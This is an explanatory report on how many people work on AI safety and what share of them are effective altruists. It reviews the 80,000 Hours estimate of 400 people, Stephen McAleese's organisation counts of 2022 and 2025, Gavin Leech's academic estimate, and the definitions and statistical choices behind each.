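# How many people work on AI safety, and what share of them are effective altruists

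## What is counted, and what makes someone an effective altruist

AI safety is work to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It has two broad branches. Technical AI safety is research and engineering on the AI systems themselves, such as alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and tends to do). AI governance is policy, strategy, legal and advocacy work on AI risk, including work on liability law, auditing standards and treaties. In some counts it appears as "non-technical AI safety".

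No census of the field exists. A 2025 count, which added up the relevant staff at each organisation on a list, came to about 1,100 full-time equivalents. *Loss of control*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates a few thousand people. Benjamin Todd, one of the nonprofit's founders, is "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment, the problem of AI systems having goals their makers did not intend.

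Both figures can be right. The lower one measures working time at organisations that present themselves as AI safety organisations. The higher one also includes people who work on major AI risks elsewhere, and 80,000 Hours says some of them do not focus on loss of control to AI.

### The choices behind a count

Marta, an invented researcher, teaches computer science at a university. She spends 40% of her working time on robustness, which means keeping AI models reliable when their inputs are unusual or hostile. She spends the rest on lectures and a project about image compression. Whether she belongs in a count of AI safety workers, and as what fraction of a worker, depends on four decisions about how to count.

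One decision is which harms to include. Many counts cover only existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, set unusually explicit rules. He included only time spent on work related to potentially existential risks, and left out wider AI safety and AI ethics work even where it might lower those risks indirectly. Suppose Marta spends 40% of her time on robustness, half of it on stopping people from tricking chatbots into helping with weapons and half on car cameras that misread road signs. A count of all serious AI harms would include the full 40%. Hilton's rules would probably include only the chatbot half, or 20%, though a defence she develops for cameras may also work on chatbots, in which case the split is a guess.

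The count also depends on whose work qualifies. Marta is a researcher, so any rule would count her, but her project also has a manager who handles the budget and two doctoral students who are still learning the methods. Hilton excluded people who were building skills for a later safety job, as well as engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but have another main purpose. He separately estimated that around 800 people worked in complementary roles, compared with 400 doing the work directly. Including them would triple his total, but he said he was highly uncertain about the 800.

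The count also depends on the unit. A headcount counts people, while a full-time equivalent (FTE) measures working time, so two half-time workers make one FTE. Marta is one person and 0.4 FTE, and a count restricted to people who work on safety full time leaves her out. A hundred researchers like her would be 100 people, 40 FTE, or no full-time workers. Writers often switch units without saying so. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, for example, gives the 2025 count of 1,100 FTE as a number of people. If many contributors work part time, as Marta does, the number of people is well above 1,100.

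The last decision is where to look for people to count. A count based on a list of AI safety organisations will miss Marta, who is in a computer science department. 80,000 Hours suspects that 1,100 is too low for this reason. Such a count can also be too high if it includes an organisation's whole staff when some of them work on other subjects.

Researchers can also count by job instead of by employer. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, did this for the people who design, train and deploy AI systems in the United States, a different workforce from AI safety. Its researchers defined the work by the skills it requires and by its direct contribution to building AI. They trained a classifier to recognise such roles in job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, and used a dataset of employee profiles to estimate how many people hold them. A similar method for safety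 could find Marta in her department if her profile mentioned robustness, but if it said only "lecturer", she would again go uncounted.

### Effective altruism and its part in the field

Effective altruism, or EA, is a philosophy and social movement based on using evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, describes a set of principles with no fixed cause: some actions do far more good than others, how near or similar others are to us should not decide whom we help, beliefs should follow evidence, and resources spent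 on one problem are not available for another. Effective altruists look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected by others, which has led them to malaria nets, factory farming, pandemics and AI.

Charities for global health and for animals existed long before effective altruism, whereas AI safety "grew up inside EA", as one commenter wrote in the forum discussion *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, people inspired by the movement joined the computer scientist Stuart Russell in founding the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and others helped to start alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That is the movement's own account, but the field's funding also suggests close ties to EA. The safety nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a foundation inspired by EA and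 formerly called Open Philanthropy, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. EA organisations also steer people towards jobs in the field. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would concentrate on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can compete with people at almost all intellectual work, and on connecting its users with related roles.

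This history may not describe the present workforce. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that AI safety now has its own ways of bringing people in, that many join because they care about AI and not because of EA, and that the field is in practice becoming a separate movement. Olvera draws on familiarity with the field and gives no figures. If the impression is right, the share of effective altruists would be higher among people who joined in 2016 than among recent recruits.

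### Four kinds of connection

"What share of AI safety workers are effective altruists?" can be read in at least four ways, and Marta's example again helps to tell them apart. As a student she joined her university's EA group, took its reading course on AI, and chose to work on robustness as a result. She drifted away from the group after graduating and would now answer "no" if a survey asked whether she is an effective altruist. She still gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities, which she chooses by cost per life saved. The university pays her salary, and a government grant pays for her research.

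EA identification means calling oneself an effective altruist or a member of the EA community. Marta does not count as an effective altruist on this measure. It is the easiest of the four measures to ask about, because one survey question is enough, but a person's answer can change with the label's reputation even if their work and opinions stay the same.

EA entry means having come to AI safety through EA ideas, contacts, groups, courses or career advice. Marta came this way, and apparently so did Olvera, who read a book on effective altruism while working as a diplomat in west Africa, flew to California for the movement's 2017 conference, and by 2023 was tracking which countries had rules on AI. People who entered through EA still count as EA entrants if they later leave the community. Someone can also identify as an effective altruist without having entered through EA. For example, an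 engineer may come from ordinary machine learning, make friends with effective altruists at work, and later start to identify as one.

A worker may also hold the movement's values without using its name. Marta's giving fits the principles well, and *Effective altruism in depth* says that anyone who applies them in looking for better ways to help others is "participating in effective altruism". That standard would include many people who have never heard of the movement and exclude some who seem to be inside it. A participant in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* reported that many "EA" safety workers do not accept cause neutrality (the readiness to switch to whatever problem offers the most good) or the widening of moral concern to other beings, and simply want to prevent a catastrophe that they think is near. Counting by values would therefore require several survey questions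 and an agreed threshold for who qualifies.

The remaining connection is having an employer or funder with ties to EA. Marta has neither at present, but she would gain this connection if Coefficient Giving paid for her next project, even if her beliefs stayed the same. Grants leave records, so these ties are comparatively easy to trace, but they are poor evidence of anyone's convictions. They are also getting harder to classify. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of leading AI companies as sources of safety funding, alongside the long-standing donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Whether a gift from an Anthropic engineer counts as "EA money" depends on that engineer's own connection to EA.

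Marta is therefore an effective altruist by entry and by values, but not by identification or by funding. Outsiders sometimes use a broader definition than any of these. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, uses the name "EA formation" for the whole rationalist community, a network that grew out of a blog about reasoning in the mid-2000s. The two communities overlap, but we cannot tell from a critic's label how many rationalists would accept it.

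### Why people want the numbers

The oldest reason to count the people working on AI safety is to judge how neglected the problem is. The argument is that when few people work on a problem, a newcomer can take on one of the most useful tasks, which in a crowded field would already be taken. 80,000 Hours applies this argument to AI risk, and compares the field with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000–4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has over 8,000.

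In a simple model where each doubling of the workforce brings the same amount of extra progress, progress grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, N, and the contribution of one more worker is proportional to 1/N. An additional person would therefore contribute three times as much in a field of 1,100 as in a field of 3,300. That difference matters to someone choosing between two causes of similar importance, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about how large the risk is. Hilton, who raised his own estimate from 300 to 400 FTE, doubted that the change should alter anyone's decision.

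The comparisons need care because the definitions differ between the two sides. The Nature Conservancy's figure includes all its employees, so it should be compared with a count of the AI field that includes support staff. Neglect can also be measured in absolute or relative terms. *What is effective altruism?*, an older version of the movement's introduction, compared a couple of hundred alignment researchers with tens of thousands of people making AI more powerful. *Effective altruism in depth* compares a few thousand with hundreds of thousands, or possibly millions. The number of alignment researchers rose perhaps tenfold between the two versions, but the ratio hardly changed.

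Some people inside the movement think AI safety is no longer neglected. One participant in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* argued that governments had taken an interest and that the British government's AI groups alone must have hired a hundred people. Another reader asked Hilton whether the 400 ought to become 500 or 500,000. The answer depends on how much work the problem requires and how quickly returns fall as people join, which a headcount does not measure.

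Funders and training programmes have a more practical use for the figures. Anyone deciding how many fellowships to offer needs to know how many jobs exist for the graduates, and a donor needs to know how many salaries depend on the next grant. These questions have become pressing because so much of the money now comes from AI companies' success. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Chen, by contrast, asks what happens to safety funding if the leading companies lose 80% of their value within two years. FTE is the better unit for this purpose, and the total has to include support staff because they draw salaries too.

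The share of effective altruists has become a political question. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", one of several attacks by Trump administration officials that Nolan and Forlini describe. The following month *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in a Stanford student newspaper, alleged that a network of EA-affiliated committees, foundations and nonprofits had planned the public campaign for slower AI development. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) criticizes the movement from the other side, arguing that it is too close to the AI companies to restrain them.

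None of these charges depends entirely on a headcount, since a small group with money and good connections can have a large influence. But people can easily take them as claims about who works in the field, and then confuse two different fractions. Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which concerns the share of effective altruists who work in AI. The share of AI safety workers who are effective altruists depends instead on the total number of AI safety workers, which is disputed. If 1,000 people in AI safety called themselves effective altruists, they would make up 91% of a field of 1,100 people and a third of a field of 3,000.

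## Early guesses and the 80,000 Hours estimate of 400 people

The first published figures for the size of the field were guesses, most of them a sentence long. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. Gavin Leech (2020) quotes this estimate in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* as one of the figures that helped persuade him to take up the subject. McAleese (2022) lists most of the other early figures in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, before making his own count.

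Benjamin Todd's figures on that list come from a 2022 Twitter thread in which he argued against the idea that AI safety was saturated. He estimated that about ten groups had about ten researchers each, or 100 in total, up from about 30 in 2017. Todd later told McAleese in a comment that he had written the thread off the top of his head and left out the latest year of growth. By then he was using a figure of 300 technical researchers, which he thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Replacing 100 with 300 raises the implied growth rate over five years from 27% to 58% a year.

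McAleese also cites an article in the news outlet Vox, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, for an estimate of about 50 people working full time on technical AI safety in 2020. That year is probably too late, because the EA Handbook (2020), an introductory reading list, reposted the article in November 2020 with a link to Vox dated 21 December 2018. For 2021, McAleese cites a presentation whose speaker thought that fewer than 100 people worked full time on technical alignment, and for 2022, a forum post that put the number at about 150.

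*(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022) gave a guess of 100–200 full-time technical researchers. According to a footnote, the range was based on figures of "fewer than 100" for 2017 and "around 50" for 2018, 430 respondents to a survey of effective altruists who worked on AI in some way (governance included), and a claim that an introductory course in Cambridge had close to 100 facilitators, most of whom did not do technical research themselves. Because the range is partly based on the 2017 and 2018 figures, the three are not independent estimates.

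tlevin also looked at a conference in Boston, where 89 of about 970 people listed technical AI safety research as an area of expertise. If 10,000 effective altruists had the same interests, about 920 of them would say so too (tlevin wrote about 700). But the first five names in alphabetical order belonged to four undergraduates and a doctoral student, and tlevin knew that one of the undergraduates had no plans to go into the field.

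Even at a single date, the count depended heavily on the list used. Leech reviewed several in 2020. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, and to his knowledge 37 of them worked on AI safety full time. An annual literature review covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. A mailing list run by 80,000 Hours had 400 members, nearly all junior. The largest number, 778, was the total number of names in AI Watch, a public database that included many people who were inactive or worked on other risks.

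### From 300 to 400

In 2022, the first version of 80,000 Hours' long article *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* estimated that around 300 people worldwide were working directly on the problem. The estimate took three or four hours' work with the AI Watch data, and McAleese records its 90% interval as 100 to 1,500. On 19 December 2022 the nonprofit replaced it with 400 and an interval of 200 to 1,000. Hilton explained in January 2023 how he had arrived at the new number. He meant it as a better estimate of the same field, and did not think the field had grown noticeably in between.

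The technical share also rose, from about two thirds to about three quarters. The number of people in technical research grew from roughly 200 to roughly 300, while the number in governance and advocacy stayed at about 100.

Besides trainees and people building general-purpose systems, Hilton excluded anyone whose work might reduce the risk indirectly, such as by improving how institutions make decisions, making war between great powers less likely or building up effective altruism. He also excluded his own time writing about AI risk for 80,000 Hours. He included some staff who were neither researchers nor engineers if they seemed to work directly on safety or governance, and he admitted that the boundary was uncertain. The published figure is "around 400 people", but he estimated full-time equivalents (FTE).

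He then made the estimate in three ways, each with its own figure for technical work and for governance.

### Staff records in AI Watch

The first method used AI Watch, a database of people, organisations and the positions people hold at them. Issa Rice began building it in October 2017 with funding from Vipul Naik. Contributors enter each position by hand from the organisation's team page, archived copies of that page on the Wayback Machine, LinkedIn, blog posts and Facebook.

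Rice set no firm criteria for inclusion. He looked for public work on AI safety that was new or at least an original summary, such as an academic paper or a substantial comment under a blog post. He also noted whose names kept coming up in discussion. He included office managers and other general staff, though he was unsure whether he should, and left out funders. If an organisation worked on several global risks or was trying to build AGI, he tried to add only the people who worked on safety. When he could not tell who they were, he added everyone.

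That last habit makes the database too large, and so do unrecorded departures. AI Watch often lacks start or end dates for positions because they are hard to find, and a person without an end date looks like a current employee. The instructions for AI Watch contributors include several automatic checks for these errors. One searches each organisation for different entries with the same surname, to catch a person listed as both Alex and Alexander. Another finds people who seem to hold two current positions at the same organisation, which often means that somebody forgot to add an end date to the earlier one.

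Other faults make it too small. Rice himself named individual researchers, former staff and interns as the main gaps. In November 2022, a month before 80,000 Hours published the new estimate, a reader of McAleese's post said the database seemed "very bad". It lacked John Wentworth, Mark Xu and other active researchers, many of them mentors in MATS, a training programme for alignment research. As far as the reader could tell, it also lacked four whole organisations: Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. By McAleese's figures, those four had about 26 researchers, a modest number beside a total of 400. The same reader pointed out that the movement's official introduction and 80,000 Hours both gave 300 and had both used AI Watch, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

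For each organisation in the database, Hilton looked at how many staff were listed overall, how many in 2022 and how many were researchers, then judged how much working time went directly into reducing existential risk. This gave 196 FTE on technical safety and 151 on governance. He warned that missing organisations could make the result too low, and that duplicates and people who had moved on could make it too high.

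### A fraction of academic computer science

Marta, the invented university researcher from the previous section, would probably not appear in a database of AI safety organisations. The second method is meant to include people like her. It adapts the estimate by Leech, who argued that counts of the field missed much useful work in universities because the people doing it did not call it AI safety or had other reasons for doing it.

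He started with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000, and multiplied it by the share of their work that helps with the control of AGI. To find that share he split it into four quantities:

- C, the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, meaning what systems can do
- S, the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of present systems
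- CS, the share of capabilities work that is also short-term safety work
- SL, the share of short-term safety work that is also useful for long-term safety

The relevant share is then (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL). The first term covers work such as making a model robust to noise, which a developer may do only to make the product work. The second covers work that was about safety from the start.

None of the four values is known. Suppose, for illustration, that C is 90%, S is 4%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. The first term is then 0.45% and the second 0.4%, and their sum, 0.85%, of 90,000 academics is 765. If SL is 1% instead, the result is about 77. SL multiplies both terms, so the result is proportional to it, and it is also the value researchers disagree about most. Someone who thinks work on present systems will be of no use for AGI would set SL to zero, which makes the result zero regardless of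 the size of academia.

Leech wanted to estimate how much academics contribute, rather than how many there are. He therefore assumed that a unit of neighbouring academic work was 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed at AGI, and still estimated that academia's contribution was of the same order of magnitude as the explicit safety field's. Several commenters thought the discount was too small. One argued that alignment needs focused attention and that the explicit field did something like 70% of the work when weighted by value. Another was unsure whether ignorance of the larger risk would make a researcher's work 10% or 98% less useful. By contrast, a commenter who put AI models into hospital radiology clinics objected that a model of academia left out the great deal of robustness work companies were doing for commercial reasons. Leech concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument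 is sound".

Leech also tried to count the people at safety organisations, but this count has problems too. Forum users who compared it with staff pages in 2022 found that it listed 34 people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the AI safety research group had four, and 40 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose website showed nine research staff. Leech replied that he had included scholars in an Oxford programme that he expected to grow, and that people close to the Berkeley institute had told him it was much larger than its website showed. Asked for a current figure, he guessed that 600 people were seriously working on at least one alignment project, and that this might amount to 350 full-time equivalents. He did not want the second guess treated as authoritative, but the gap between the two suggests that many people in the field also had other work.

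For the 80,000 Hours estimate, Hilton divided Leech's organisations into technical and governance groups, changed the academic fractions to match his own stricter rules, and added an allowance for relevant academics outside computer science. The stricter rules fit poorly with Leech's argument, which was about the kind of indirect work that Hilton excluded. This method gave 580 FTE on technical safety, more than twice as many as either of the other methods, and 100 on governance.

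### Combining the three methods

For the third and simplest method, Hilton took the organisation count McAleese had published three months earlier and moved a few organisations between categories to match the other two methods.

| Method | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Governance FTE (90% interval) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch staff records | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech's estimate, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
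| McAleese's count, adjusted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |

He combined them using the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. For technical work, ∛(196 × 580 × 267) is about 312. For governance, ∛(151 × 100 × 81) is about 107. The total is 419, which rounds to the published 400. Technical work makes up 74% of the total, close to the published three quarters.

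An ordinary average would have given 458 instead of 419. The geometric mean is lower because it works with ratios, so an estimate of twice the true value and an estimate of half of it cancel exactly, whereas their ordinary average would be too high. This makes the geometric mean sensible when estimates may be wrong by a factor of two or three, though here it changes the answer by only about 40 people. Leaving out Leech's academic method would lower the total by more, roughly 80 people, because the geometric means of the other two methods are 229 technical and 111 governance, or about 340 in all.

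To calculate the interval, Hilton also assumed that each estimate was approximately lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. In a lognormal distribution centred on 400, the true value is as likely to be below 200 as above 800. This suits a headcount, which cannot be less than zero but can easily be several times larger than expected. The fit is only rough, because the mean of a lognormal distribution always lies above the geometric midpoint of its interval, and in three of the six intervals here it lies below. For technical work in AI Watch, for example, the midpoint is √(76 × 536), or 202, and the stated mean is 196.

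Under the lognormal assumption, a single factor describes each interval. Dividing the central value by this factor gives the lower end, and multiplying by it gives the upper end. For technical work, the factors for the three methods are about 2.7, 3.8 and 2.2. The factor for the combined estimate depends on whether the methods tend to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined factor is 1.85. If the errors are perfectly correlated, none of them cancel, and the combined factor is the geometric mean of the three, about 2.8.

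The next table shows the interval recalculated under both assumptions and one in between. The totals assume that the technical and governance figures are either both too high or both too low.

| Errors of the three methods | Technical FTE | Governance FTE | Total FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 168–578 | 64–179 | 230–760 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 132–735 | 52–222 | 180–960 |
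| Fully shared | 110–886 | 44–261 | 150–1,150 |

The published interval of 200 to 1,000 is close to the middle row. The errors in the three methods are unlikely to be completely independent. Hilton applied the same rules to all three, so if he judged too strictly what counts as direct work, he made all three estimates too low. McAleese relied on team pages and LinkedIn, as the contributors to AI Watch do, so an out-of-date team page would mislead both. At least two of the methods would miss a safety researcher at an organisation that nobody had thought to list. But the errors are unlikely to be fully shared either, because the academic estimate depends on guesses about overlapping research that have nothing to do with team pages.

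### Support staff, and a decision to stop

The estimate of 800 people in complementary roles comes from a separate and much less reliable calculation. Hilton picked the organisations for which AI Watch had enough data on researchers, compared the number of researchers with total staff in 2022, and averaged the ratios. He then applied that average to the whole field. This gave a mean estimate of 770 FTE, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357.

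The lower end of 2 cannot be right, because AI Impacts, a single small group, had two support staff on its website in 2022, as McAleese noted. The figure probably comes from treating the ratio as normally distributed, since a normal distribution that is very wide compared with its mean extends close to zero or below. The mean may also be too high. It implies nearly two support workers for every person doing the work directly, in a database that sometimes lists an organisation's entire staff because nobody could tell which of them worked on safety. AI Impacts had two researchers and two support staff. At that ratio, the field would have had about 400 support workers and about 800 people in total, compared with 1,200 in Hilton's figures.

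Hilton spent about two days on all of this. He stopped because he thought more work would not improve the estimate enough to affect anyone's decision. The data had large faults that were hard to fix, and he hoped the many small misjudgements would roughly cancel out. That is reasonable for independent mistakes about individual organisations, some too high and some too low, but errors shared by all three methods would not cancel out.

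His other reason was that the interval was meant to cover different reasonable definitions of working directly on existential risk, as well as uncertainty about the facts. Even a complete list of everyone in the field, with their hours, would not have settled whether a particular robustness project belonged in the total.

Stopping there was defensible because the estimate was meant to judge how neglected the problem was, and both 200 and 1,000 people are very few for a problem that might threaten everyone. The fivefold range matters much more for working out what share of the field are effective altruists.

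## Stephen McAleese's organisation counts of 2022 and 2025

Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, produced the count that Hilton adapted for his third method. Published on 28 September 2022, it estimated that about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 100 on non-technical work. McAleese repeated the count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) and estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTE), which make up the 1,100 FTE that 80,000 Hours quotes. He listed the figures for each organisation in both years, so readers can check the totals and see which organisations accounted for the growth.

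### The 2022 list

McAleese's method is to list every organisation that works on AI safety, estimate how many people at each one do such work, and add up the estimates. In 2022 he defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded problems like biased algorithms and the safety of self-driving cars. He used "researchers" to mean anyone working on the problem, and counted them in full-time equivalents.

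McAleese preferred to use a web page that named all of an organisation's researchers. His second choice was what someone who worked there told him. If he had neither, he collected papers and posts and counted the different authors. He trusted LinkedIn's staff numbers least.

The technical list had 21 named groups with 197 researchers between them. The largest were the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) with 25, DeepMind and OpenAI with 20 each, and Anthropic with 15. Another row, "Other", held 80 people, or 29% of the technical total of 277. These were independent researchers, students writing theses on AI safety and participants in training programmes such as MATS. McAleese first used the number of authors on the Alignment Forum for this row, but a reader pointed out that four or five of eight leading authors there already worked at organisations on the list. He then looked up everyone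 who had posted in the previous six months and kept only those not already counted elsewhere in the table.

The non-technical list changed more under criticism. Its total was first 93, and a commenter argued for about 55, saying that CSET does not focus on AI safety and that two other organisations had no full-time researchers in the area. McAleese removed those two, lowered several other entries, added a few people elsewhere and ended with 86. He kept CSET at 10 even after the commenter insisted that the real number was well below that. He estimated that it had a core group of about five and had put out more than 20 publications that year, roughly half on AI governance.

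Every row also had a lower and an upper bound. McAleese summed each set, which gave ranges of 99 to 558 for technical work and 41 to 203 for non-technical work. Adding the bounds assumes that every row is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the technical range would narrow to about 200 to 375. As with Hilton's interval, a fair range lies between the two. Neither range accounts for organisations missing from the list, which McAleese warned could make the true figures higher.

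### The 2025 list

For the 2025 count, McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that browses the web and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS also gave him data. He then checked each organisation's website, team page, LinkedIn and recent output himself, and settled on a number, which he called "an intuitive guess". Unlike in 2022, he gave no ranges. He also dropped the "Other" row, so the 2025 technical figure includes no independent researchers except two who have their own rows.

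The first version listed 70 technical organisations with 645 FTE and 45 non-technical ones with 489. Of the technical FTE, 620 were at organisations still active. A reader noticed that Apart Research, a group that runs research sprints, appeared twice in the technical table, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. McAleese corrected the mistake by replacing the two rows with a single one of 30, and the active total fell to 604.

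The corrected post still has small inconsistencies. Its text gives 70 technical organisations and 629 FTE, but the table has 69 rows, which add up to 629 FTE although the printed total is 645. For non-technical work, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTE, while the table has 45 organisations and 489 FTE. These differences don't affect the overall figure when it is rounded to 1,100. The calculations below use the table rows, which give 604 active technical FTE and 489 non-technical FTE.

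The entries for AI companies are a more serious weakness. Google DeepMind has 30 technical FTE, Anthropic 40, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. These four guesses make up 15% of the technical total. When a reader asked why the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low, McAleese replied that he had inferred them partly from research agendas and publications, and had counted teams working full time on safety or interpretability. He added that he might be too low because both companies were growing fast. Another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. On the non-technical side, OpenAI and DeepMind have 10 each, the same as in 2022, when McAleese marked both numbers as low-confidence guesses. Anthropic has no non-technical row.

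### Reconstructing earlier years

Both posts include a graph of the field's growth since its early days. McAleese counted the field only in 2022 and 2025, and reconstructed the other years from the organisations' founding dates.

In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero at its founding to its 2022 size. His table listed DeepMind with 20 safety researchers and a founding date of 2012, so the model gives it two in 2013 and ten in 2017. He added up these lines and fitted an exponential curve to the total, which rose by about 28% a year. The number of organisations rose by about 14% a year. Extending the curve gave 1,000 technical researchers by 2028.

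Part of that curve comes from assuming that every organisation grows in a straight line. As new ones join, the estimated total can only grow faster, whatever really happened. A group that grew fast and then stopped, or that lost half its staff, looks the same as one that hired steadily. Organisations that closed before 2022 are missing, so the early totals are too low.

For 2025 McAleese made an even simpler assumption, that each organisation had been its present size since it was founded. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, because it had 30 FTE in 2025 and he now gave its founding date as 2010. A reader who had been around the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI, and thought his graph was too high for that year. McAleese agreed, attributed the error to his assumption, and suggested that linear growth from one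 FTE might be more realistic, though it would be wrong for groups that expanded quickly and then levelled off.

The choice of rule matters a lot. The table applies both rules to the rows of the 2025 technical list. For groups that have since closed, the straight-line version assumes they reached their listed size in their final year.

| Year | Constant size since founding | Straight-line growth from one FTE | Estimates from other evidence |
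|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | At most 30, from one reader's memory |
| 2017 | 110 | 43 | About 30 (Todd); fewer than 100 (80,000 Hours) |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 | 277 (McAleese's first count) |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | |

The straight-line rule fits better in the early years, when the organisations that now dominate the list were small or did not exist. The count McAleese made in 2022 is about halfway between the two rules' estimates for that year. Applied to the same list of organisations, one rule gives growth of 24% a year from 2017 to 2025 and the other gives 39%.

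McAleese's published growth rates for 2010 to 2025 all use the constant-size rule. They are 24% a year for the number of technical organisations, 21% for technical FTE, and about 30% for both non-technical organisations and non-technical FTE. The 30% figure is the least secure. He found that a straight line fitted the non-technical data well, but a straight line rises by the same amount every year and so has no single percentage growth rate. He may have calculated the 30% from the rise in non-technical FTE from 10 in 2010 to 489 in 2025, which works out at 30% a year. If so, the figure depends on the 10 governance staff whom the rule assigns to DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began.

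A reader of the second post compared the 21% annual growth in technical FTE with the growth of the teams making AI more capable, which the reader put at 30–40% a year. On those figures, safety researchers would be a shrinking share of the people working on AI. The worry is fair, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the 21% would be considerably higher under the straight-line rule.

### How the old forecast did

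The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025. McAleese found that this was 22% below his new count, originally 620, or 20% below the corrected count of 604.

The model's 2025 estimate was too low mostly because its starting point was too low. At 28% growth a year, 484 people in 2025 corresponds to about 230 in 2022, well below the 277 in his table. The data behind the curve still had the first draft's figures for several groups. For example, they included 50 people for the Alignment Forum, treated as an organisation founded in 2018, where the revised table had 80 under "Other". Starting from 277 and growing at 28% a year, the model would have given 581, only 4% below the corrected count.

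The second list is longer partly because McAleese searched harder, so its match with the forecast is weaker evidence for the growth model than it would be if the two counts measured the same thing.

### Growth between the two counts

McAleese's rounded totals imply that technical AI safety work grew by 26% a year between 2022 and 2025, from 300 people to 600, and non-technical work by 71% a year, from 100 to 500. The whole field would have grown by 40% a year, from 400 to 1,100. With the unrounded table totals, technical work grew by 30% a year and non-technical work by 78%.

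Sorting the 2025 rows by whether the organisation was on the 2022 list, and if not, by when it began, gives a clearer picture.

| Organisations in the 2025 count | Technical FTE | Non-technical FTE |
|---|---|---|
| On the 2022 list | 223 | 166 |
| Founded by 2022 but not on the list | 143 | 128 |
| New since 2022 | 238 | 195 |
| Total | 604 | 489 |

The 21 technical groups named in 2022 hardly grew in total, from 197 FTE to 223 in 2025. Anthropic went from 15 to 40 and Apart Research from 4 to 30, but OpenAI went from 20 to 15, CHAI from 25 to 10 and the Center for AI Safety from 10 to 5. Technical work ended at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at New York University, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the other table lists with five people doing advocacy. Far more of the growth came from new organisations. The largest are the UK's AI Security Institute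 with 50 technical FTE, the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research with 31 and 19, and the interpretability company Goodfire with 29.

The two counts are not comparable in the middle row. It includes the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20 FTE), which McAleese dates to 2018, and university groups at Northeastern, Wisconsin and Peking. If all 143 people in the row were already doing this work in 2022 and none were in the "Other" row, the true technical figure for that year would have been 420, and growth since then would have been only 13% a year. That assumption is extreme, because MATS, which has 20 of the 143, only began in 2021 and its participants were in "Other". Technical work therefore probably grew by between 13% and 30% a year, unless the number of independents, whom the second count leaves out, also rose sharply.

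### How much of the non-technical growth is wider inclusion

In the non-technical table, 128 FTE belong to organisations that existed in 2022 but that McAleese did not list that year. These organisations include the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, with 15 FTE each. Both study the effects of AI on society, such as surveillance, discrimination and the power of large companies. Most of this work would not have counted under the 2022 definition, which excluded questions like AI bias.

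The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) in Cambridge is on both lists and shows the same shift. In 2022 a commenter persuaded McAleese to cut its entry from 10 to 4, because one of the five people on its relevant web page was already counted at another institute and another did not seem to work on safety. In 2025 its entry was 25. A staff member replied that this included people working on ethics and the humanities as well as governance, and that perhaps a quarter worked on the risks of transformative AI. By that estimate, the centre's safety staff grew from 4 to about 6 in three years.

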